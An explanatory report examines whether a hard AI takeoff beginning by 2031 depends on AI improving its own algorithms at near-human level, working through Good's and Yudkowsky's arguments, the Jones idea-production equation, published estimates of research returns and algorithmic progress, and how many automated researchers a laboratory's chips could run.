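# Whether a hard AI takeoff within five years depends on AI improving its own algorithms near human level

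## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. Estimates of how long it would take range from minutes to centuries, and many of the short ones depend on AI improving the methods for building AI. If AI systems could do AI research about as well as human researchers do now, they could improve these methods, the improved systems could do the next round of research better or faster, and the cycle could repeat. The claim is that a hard takeoff within five years, meaning one that begins in that time and lasts months or less, depends on this feedback loop.

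Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, gives a concrete version in which a company has privately built a model that outperforms its best researchers and engineers at improving AI. The model needs no sleep, and the company can copy it. By her figures, training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, so the machines that trained one automated researcher could then run many copies of it. (The ratio depends on how long each copy runs, so it supports the claim that there would be many copies better than it supports any particular number.) Some copies propose changes to the way a network learns, and others write the code and test the changes on small models. Most ideas fail, but the few that work go into the next training run, which produces a better researcher than the models that designed it. If some of the changes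 also make models need less computing power to run, the same machines can run more copies.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives dates for a similar sequence of events. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) briefly describes it for participants who did not know it. In that description, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then runs its own open-ended research programmes on thousands of processors, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow.

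### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, which is that the design work has to repeat. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and restates it in the same iterated form.

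The weak part of Good's claim is the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of economic models of the loop in which the explosion can fail to happen even after AI has taken over the research. New improvements may get harder to find faster than the researchers get better at finding them, or some input that AI cannot supply may hold up everything else. Good also assumed an easier starting point. His machine was already far better than human designers, whereas the present-day claim starts with AI roughly equal to them, so the extra speed has to come from the number of copies, how fast they work and the improvements they make along the way. Good was also wrong about the timing, since Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes his forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before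 the end of the twentieth century.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" and may also have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. His essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses it to mean "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms" and explains the effect with the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor puts the interest into more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total rises exponentially. Yudkowsky expected an AI working on itself to behave more abruptly than exponential growth. Either its improvements would soon stop producing further improvements, or its capabilities would rise steeply within weeks or hours. He thought a gradual climb was unlikely because it would require a law of diminishing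 returns of exactly the right strength.

A reader commenting under *Hard Takeoff* fairly objected that m, the growth rate, can take any value. At 3 percent a year the total doubles in 23 years, and at 3 percent a day it doubles in 23 days. Because the same equation describes both cases, the existence of a loop isn't enough by itself to predict a fast takeoff, and someone has to estimate the rate. Yudkowsky also proposed in the essay that the break comes when an AI can do AI theory the way human researchers do, an idea that has lasted.

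Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives the formula as rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply after "crossover", the point at which most of it comes from the AI itself.

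The summary uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10 percent faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but negligible, because the product does a much smaller share of the work than it does in the loop the claim describes.

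### How AI progress is made

Developers make a modern AI model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network (in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers) mostly to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. In post-training, developers train the model to imitate worked examples, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Researchers try their ideas on smaller runs before committing months of machine time to a large one.

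Computing power, or compute, has three uses. Training compute builds the models a company releases. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they serve customers or work as researchers in the loop. These uses compete for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of any of the three kinds of compute, human labour or good data as a possible bottleneck.

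A laboratory can get a better model by using more training compute or better algorithms. The usual measure of the algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If A doubles, reaching that level takes half the compute. One simple way to track A is to measure how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this training time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of A, or one every nine months. GPT-2 is small and old, and they caution that a fuller measure would include what models can do beyond predicting text and consider the possibility that the gains differ with scale.

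The fastest scenarios rely on AI improving software, because new chips need factories, power and construction time, while a laboratory can use a better training method on the chips it already owns. Here, a "software-driven intelligence explosion" means that AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI improves algorithms, data and code, without needing more chips.

Algorithms may not matter enough to drive a hard takeoff. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how AI progress over the past decade would have changed if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Automated researchers would supply those last two inputs. The evidence is weak, since the answers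 varied widely and suspiciously many respondents chose exactly 0 or 100 percent, possibly because they misunderstood the question. Respondents were also judging a decade in which compute grew very fast, whereas it would hardly grow in the software-only scenario.

### Two meanings of "within five years"

"Within five years" can mean when the takeoff starts or how long it lasts. In the first sense, the takeoff begins by the end of 2031. In the second, it lasts less than five years, whenever it begins.

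A much-cited survey question treats five years as the length of the takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group, has put the question to AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the same survey that the 2024 paper describes, asked some respondents how likely an argument was to be broadly correct. The argument supposes that "AI systems do nearly all research and development". Improvements in AI would then speed up technology, including further AI, and over "a short period (less than 5 years)" this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents split roughly evenly.

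The question gives no start date, so a researcher who expects AI to take over research in 2080 can call the argument "quite likely" and still expect nothing unusual this decade. It also covers technology in general, including medicine and materials, where clinical trials and construction take time. AI could go from human level to far superhuman in six months while the rest of technology needed ten years to catch up.

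One of the companion questions from AI Impacts comes closer to a takeoff in the sense used here. It asks respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, so that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimate the probability that, within two years of that point, some machine intelligence is vastly better than humans at all professions. But "vastly better" includes vastly cheaper, so a steep fall in price with no gain in ability would count.

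In this report, a hard takeoff "within five years" means one that begins by the end of 2031. The phrase could also mean a takeoff that lasts no more than five years, and the report covers that reading only where it leads to a different answer. For example, someone could expect the rise to take three years whenever it came, but also think AI will not be ready to begin it before 2040.

### Hard takeoff and near human level

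Writers draw the line between fast and slow takeoff in different places. Bostrom's three categories, listed in *Superintelligence 6*, cover takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, treats "hard" and "fast" as synonyms and gives a duration for a soft takeoff.

| Standard | What happens | Time it takes |
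|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, as used here | AI rises from roughly human level to far superhuman | Months or less |
| Years compressed into one, as used here | AI makes several years of progress, measured at the earlier pace | One year |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | A human-level machine leads to superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Bostrom's moderate takeoff | The same | Months or years |
| Bostrom's slow takeoff | The same | Decades or centuries |
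| Soft takeoff on LessWrong | A general AI improves itself to superintelligence | Years or decades |
| AI Impacts survey question | Technology in general advances more than ten times faster | Under five years |

A hard takeoff here covers all of Bostrom's fast category and the quick end of his moderate one. The "years compressed into one" standard is much weaker, and people often switch between the two. A laboratory that met it would end the year with the models it had expected to have three or four years later. Even that extraordinary progress could leave AI well short of far superhuman.

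"Near human level" means able to do AI research about as well as the human researchers at a leading laboratory, at similar cost. Cost is included because an AI that equals a good researcher at a thousand times the salary adds almost nothing to the supply of research. Cunningham and colleagues call nearly the same concept "R&D automatability", and they add that it does not imply automation. A laboratory may have a system that could replace its researchers but keep employing them because of regulation or slow organisational change. This difference is important because the self-improvement loop depends on research that AI actually does.

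Near human level at improving algorithms is also a lower bar than the survey's high-level machine intelligence, which has to beat people at every task. An AI could get close to human level at designing training runs and remain poor at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that the loop might keep improving a narrow set of skills that help with AI research while broader abilities lag behind. That would produce an excellent automated AI researcher, but a hard takeoff requires broader abilities too.

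"Intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He says "labour explosion" would better describe many of the models, because they track how efficiently AI runs rather than how intelligent it is. He also applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from slight AI assistance to full automation, including cases where the gains die out. A more useful term is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay fixed. This definition doesn't involve infinity, and in principle someone could check whether it is met.

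### Four parts of the claim

The claim joins several statements that can be true or false separately.

1. AI reaches near human level at AI research in time. For the takeoff to begin by the end of 2031, the automated researchers have to exist by then, at a tolerable price, and laboratories have to put them to work.

2. The loop then accelerates. Each improvement has to bring the next one forward by more than the growing difficulty of the problems pushes it back. Economists express this through the returns to research effort, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles; a fully automated loop accelerates if r is above 1.

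3. It accelerates fast enough. A loop can speed up and still take a decade over the whole rise, or speed up briefly and run out of improvements to find. If every turn of the loop includes a training run of three months, a takeoff of six months has room for two turns.

4. No other route is as fast. In *Hard Takeoff* Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the biggest factor behind a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He also considered an AI that suddenly gets hold of vastly more computing power, and a last change of design that makes a half-working general intelligence work. If something of that kind could produce a hard takeoff alone, then a hard takeoff would not depend on the loop, however well the loop worked.

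The self-improvement loop produces a hard takeoff only if AI reaches near human level in time, its progress then accelerates, and the acceleration is fast enough. Someone who gives each condition a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about a 34 percent chance of all three. If a hard takeoff could also happen by other routes, that 34 percent is only part of the total chance of one beginning by the end of 2031.

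## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

Once AI does a laboratory's research, each improvement to the AI adds research labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Progress accelerates if research labour grows faster than this difficulty.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the laboratory's chips can initially run only one researcher. Two papers double the researchers' efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers. Two researchers need three months for it, and the doubling after that, at 18 papers, takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

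If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Their total never reaches eight months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite within that time. Because the workforce doubles at every step, the steps get shorter only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. If the number of papers also doubles, every step takes two months.

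### The Jones equation

Economists have a more general version of this model. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy, and researchers have since applied it to single technologies. For AI it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting this equation to data.

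The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve A twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A:

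growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed staff and β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have roughly followed this pattern, needing more and more research effort to keep growth steady.

A human laboratory makes up for this by hiring. An automated one gets its extra labour from A itself. If an improvement halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L is compute multiplied by A, in suitable units. With compute fixed, A can take the place of L in the equation:

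growth rate of A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and the loop accelerates, while if r is below 1, the growth rate falls and the loop slows down. In the paper-writing model, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses r for a different exponent. Its threshold is also 1, but an r of 1.4 in his notation doesn't describe the same loop as an r of 1.4 here.

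Replacing L with A also requires an assumption. A measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on the compute needed to run one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat these cases separately. The number of researchers rises in exact proportion to the efficiency of running a model. When training becomes more efficient, the laboratory can train a more capable model with the same compute, but the substitution works only if doubling training efficiency makes the model worth twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable. Estimates of r for AI research depend on it because they mostly use training efficiency.

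### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.5 and, when automation begins, A is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. Three values of λ then produce one loop that slows down, one that keeps a steady pace and one that accelerates.

| λ | r | Growth rate after ten doublings of A (start = 1) | Time the ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 11.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 years |
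| 0.7 | 1.4 | 4 | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024 and the growth rate by 2 to the power of 10 × (λ − β). For λ = 0.7, the growth rate is multiplied by 2², or 4.

The equation also gives the time until the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value, which is 0.9 / ((λ − β) × g), where g is the starting growth rate. Tripling in a year corresponds to g = ln 3, about 1.10, so for λ = 0.7 the time is 0.9 / (0.2 × 1.10), or about 4.1 years. A has to rise 100,000-fold in that time.

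Most of that rise comes late. A grows about 3.5-fold in the first year, hardly more than the threefold growth a steady loop would give, then about 5-fold in the second, 12-fold in the third and more than 170-fold in the fourth. If the equation held exactly, A would reach infinity after about 4.6 years. Ord analyses this kind of singular growth, which physical limits would prevent. With an r of 1.4, several years of fast but fairly familiar progress could therefore come before anything like a hard takeoff.

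### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because the same equation describes decades of research by humans. When labour and efficiency both grow exponentially, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it for rough figures. In their example, US productivity grew 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew 5.15 percent a year, so r was about 0.27. A self-improving loop with that value would slow down quickly. Researchers with more data can estimate λ and β by regression or by finding the values that make the observed history most likely. If they have very little data, they can use a Bayesian approach, starting with a broad range of plausible values and narrowing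 it with the data they have.

Software has a better record than the economy as a whole. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them from Erdil's research group.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling problems) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), data efficiency | 1.6 |
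| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The computer vision figure is calculated from the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, which doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the number of researchers in the field. Its 5th-to-95th-percentile range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't rule out a loop that slows down. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they warn readers to be especially skeptical of the result.

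The chess estimate of r is below 1, which is some evidence against the claim. Chess engines play rated games, so Erdil and colleagues could convert the ratings of the open-source engine Stockfish into efficiency gains for 2013 to 2024. This record is far more detailed than those of most software fields. Eth and Davidson reasonably give the estimate less weight because chess engines are very different from frontier AI. The record also includes a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added neural networks, so it mixes gradual improvement with a change of method.

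In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using published papers to gauge research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, the threshold for acceleration, and at its lower end the loop would barely accelerate.

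Eth and Davidson then adjust the published estimates for factors those estimates leave out. Post-training and methods that let a model think faster add to the gains from better training algorithms, and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Some improvements also give models new abilities instead of reducing the computing power that old ones need, which could plausibly double r again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had rapidly growing computing power, while a software-only loop would have fixed hardware, so Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

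That last range is the relevant one for a software-driven intelligence explosion, and it includes the threshold of 1. The adjustments that produced it are also mostly judgement. Each is about as large as the gap between the computer vision estimate and the threshold, so someone who accepted the same data but thought hardware mattered somewhat more could reasonably arrive at an estimate below 1.

### How fast algorithms improve

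r is one growth rate divided by another, so a change in the estimated speed of algorithmic progress changes r in proportion. Ho collected the competing estimates in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, the research group where he, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their survey. In these estimates, a rate of "3 times a year" means A triples each year.

In 2024, Ho and co-authors estimated algorithmic progress in pretraining at a factor of 3 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also found about 3, with an interval from 2 to 40. That same year, Ho and other co-authors estimated 6 with their main method, and 10 and 20 with alternatives. Scher's 2025 analysis has a median of 16, though his overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess, after allowing for post-training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to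 50.

Calculating r from these rates also requires the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure this as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. In the estimates they collect, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, and each year total staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If the other two-thirds of spending is compute and grows with the stock of chips, research effort roughly triples each year. The value of r is then the logarithm of the rate of progress divided by the logarithm of 3.

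| Rate of algorithmic progress | Basis | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | Ho and co-authors (2024); Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 1.0 |
| 6 times a year | Ho and co-authors (2025), main method | 1.6 |
| 10 times a year | Ho's best guess (2026) | 2.1 |
| 16 times a year | Scher (2025), median | 2.5 |
| 60 times a year | Near the top of the 2024 estimate's interval | 3.7 |

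The right-hand column is too high for a software-only loop, because the effort in it includes growing computing power. The ratios between the rows are more useful, since they don't depend on how fast effort grows. Going from 3 to 10 times a year multiplies r by 2.1, and going from 3 to 60 multiplies it by 3.7. The first increase is smaller than the "several-fold" rise in existing estimates of r that should follow from replacing 3 with 10, according to the Epoch AI post. Even so, a doubling would move most of the estimates for AI fields well above the threshold.

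It is hard to know which row to believe. Ho describes two ways of making the estimates. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and measure how fast their training compute fell. Often only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12 (about 240 million) a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to compute, date and capability, which uses more of the data but requires assumptions about how the three are related. Ho assumed in one of his own papers that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time, and he accepts Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

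None of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training, because laboratories publish little about how much compute it uses. That omission probably makes the estimates too low, but they may also be too high because developers can tune models to capability benchmarks. As a check, Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute. The newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. The GPT-2 figure of 700-fold in seven years works out at about 2.5 times a year.

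The fastest rates are hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and if efficiency had grown 10 times a year over that period, it would have risen a million-fold. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a gain. He attributes much of it to better training data, and much of the rest to a few design changes that save more compute in larger training runs. If he is right, researchers improved algorithms less than the measured rate implies, and part of the gain would stop if computing power stopped growing. A faster measured rate would then raise the calculated r more than it raises the actual r of a software-only loop. Ho now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before, even though he tripled his estimate of the rate.

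The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year." At 3 times a year, the simple calculation puts r at the threshold, even with growing compute counted as effort. The case for an accelerating loop is therefore much stronger if progress is nearer to 6 or 10 times a year.

### The tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the Ho and Whitfill estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster about 1.5 years after full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They say this holds if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges.

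Their supplementary material shows the steps. Averaging the central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling of A raises it by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the starting rate takes log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, from recent estimates of the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then last

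4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The worked example has the same r but takes 4.1 years. Part of the gap comes from the starting speed, since a first doubling of 4.5 months corresponds to a rate of about 6 times a year and the example starts at 3. The rest comes from λ − β, which is 0.39 for Chan and colleagues and 0.2 in the example. The ratio of the exponents determines whether the loop accelerates, but the difference between them, which can be large or small for the same ratio, determines how sharply.

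This is a serious weakness in the 1.5-year figure, because data of this kind can be used to estimate the ratio much better than the difference. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, a high λ with a high β fits the history about as well as a low λ with a low β. Erdil and colleagues find that the two series are so closely correlated in the American productivity data that 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three for telling λ and β apart. They still get a usable estimate of r if they assume that λ is positive.

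The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious because it means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, so that adding people makes each of them more productive. Duplicated effort should push λ below 1, and Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the calculated time from 17 months to about 23. Halving both λ and β, to 0.7 and about 0.5, lengthens it to about 32 months.

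Another inconsistency has the opposite effect. According to the Epoch AI post, existing estimates of r rely on progress of about 3 times a year, while the calculation by Chan and colleagues starts from about 6. Using the faster rate for both would raise r and shorten the time. So 1.5 years fairly illustrates a loop with an r of about 1.4 and a fast start, but 1 to 3 years would convey the uncertainty better. That range holds only if r is above 1.

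### Objections to the estimates

It is unclear whose work to count as research effort. A measure that covers only specialists in language models misses ideas that came from computer vision, while one that covers all of computer science includes much irrelevant work. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a smaller base. If efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.6 if the number of relevant researchers doubles annually, but about 2.7 if it grows by half. Chan and colleagues reply that such errors can make the estimate too high or too low, and that leaving out a neighbouring field doesn't bias it if that field's workforce grows at the same rate as the one counted. Uncertainty about whom to count therefore makes r less certain but gives no reason to think it is below 1.

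A deeper problem is that the data may not show that research effort matters at all. If λ were zero, progress would be independent of the number of researchers, and automating them would achieve nothing. Erdil and colleagues tested this on the productivity data and could not reject a λ of zero at the usual standard of significance. In many fields, they add, no measure of research input improves the fit. They conclude only that anyone who believes research input drives output must have other reasons for believing it, not that researchers are useless. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. This is a persuasive reason to think λ is above zero, but it doesn't establish that λ is larger than β.

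Research output is also hard to measure, because training compute and algorithmic efficiency grew together throughout the period the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates of r too high. They also name omissions that would make the estimates too low, including progress in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools. Better records from the laboratories could fix the omissions. Separating the effect of researchers' work from that of compute is harder, because no leading laboratory has gone through a long period of fast algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips.

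All these estimates come from research led by people, in fields where the workforce grew gradually. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. It predicts that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in no time, though in reality some problems can't be solved until others are. Such a limit would matter if the number of researchers suddenly rose from thousands to millions, so the equation probably exaggerates the first effects of automation.

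Eth and Davidson defend the equation by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a fairly constant proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, over several decades and several orders of magnitude. This supports the shape of the curve over long periods. But cumulative production isn't research effort, and those industries didn't multiply their workforces a thousandfold in a year. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the form of the equation is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

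Smarter AI researchers could also make faster progress than the equation predicts, because most versions of it treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones. Chan and colleagues observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If improvements in A produce AI researchers with better ideas, effective labour could grow faster than A, and the loop could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1. Nobody has measured how much greater intelligence adds to research progress, so this possibility justifies wider uncertainty more than a higher estimate.

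Finally, r has to fall below 1 at some point, because there is a limit to what any algorithm can do with a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. But the tenfold pace requires A to rise about 370-fold with the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, and 100,000-fold in the worked example. A field could easily have room for a 370-fold rise but not a 100,000-fold one.

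### The starting pace

Both calculations start at the pace of human-led research. If automation suddenly increases research labour, the loop starts faster, which can matter as much as a higher r. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took one month, the worked example with r = 1.4 would reach ten times that faster starting pace in about six and a half months instead of 4.1 years.

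Even if the loop slows down over time, progress could be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises 32-fold in ten months. At the threefold yearly pace in the worked example, the same gain would take a little over three years. This would meet the weaker standard of several years of progress compressed into one, even though r is below 1, provided automation speeds up research that much at the start.

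## What AI near human level would add to research

The initial speed of self-improvement depends on how much research labour a laboratory gains when AI takes over the work. The gain can be large even if nothing special happens to intelligence at human level. While some of the work still needs a person, a laboratory can do only as much research as its staff have time for. Once AI can do every research task, chips can supply the labour, and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips supply more.

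Chan and colleagues estimate that if research were fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The US research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. They base the estimate on the price of running a model of fixed ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability chosen. At those rates, a 100-fold gain takes between eight months and two years. However, part of the price drop came from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't help on a fixed stock of chips.

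### Copies, speed, hours and shared knowledge

A company can use its chips to run many AI researchers or fewer, faster ones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that a company with computing power equal to ten million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, could run 200,000 copies of a model by using 5 percent of that power for automated research. Each copy would produce about 400 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. Several copies can cooperate on one researcher's work, so the forecast counts them as 50,000 researchers who each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human, which equals the working time of 1.5 million people.

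When each step depends on the one before it, making a researcher faster helps more than adding researchers. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can work through a month-long chain of reasoning in a day, while 30 researchers at normal speed may be unable to divide the work.

AI can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Estimates of the number of AI researchers usually already include this, because they count everything the chips produce in 24 hours.

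The benefit of shared knowledge is harder to quantify. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and working notes as existing ones, without years of education or training. They can exchange code and experiment logs directly, and presumably they won't leave to start a competing company.

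### From chips to millions of researchers

Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers, if AI were good enough. Their calculation is one division:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher per day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers.

The first number is roughly what OpenAI could generate in a day on the chips it uses to run models. The second is their estimate of what a model writes while doing a day's worth of research. They allow the second number to be ten times larger or smaller, so the answer lies between 2 million and 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to the low end.

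Of the two numbers, the daily output is better supported. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates OpenAI's output in September 2025 in two ways. The first, based on the company's hardware for running models (equal to about 480,000 H100s), gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second, based on about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages plus use by other companies' software, gives about 20 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed around 35 trillion a day that summer. So 10¹³, or 10 trillion, is more likely too low than too high. But using all of it for research would mean serving no customers. If OpenAI gave research only a twentieth of this capacity, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 1 million, and the low end to 100,000.

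The number of tokens needed for a day's work is much less certain. Chan and colleagues take their figure from a benchmark of AI research tasks in which models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The models may need far more than that to match a good researcher's day of work. Epoch AI tries other conversions. One assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute. Another uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work.

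| Basis of the conversion | Tokens for a day's work | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Runs on an AI research benchmark (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Estimated computing power of a human brain (Epoch AI) | Not used | About 100,000 |

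Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

The largest assumption, made by Chan and colleagues, is that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. But it might be a bigger model or need to think for much longer. If a day's work took 100 times as much computing power, 20 million researchers would become 200,000. At 1,000 times, there would be 20,000, only about twice the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at all the frontier laboratories. Eth and Davidson's claim that automated researchers would outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude would therefore still hold at 100 times the computing power, but the claim of "at least millions" would not.

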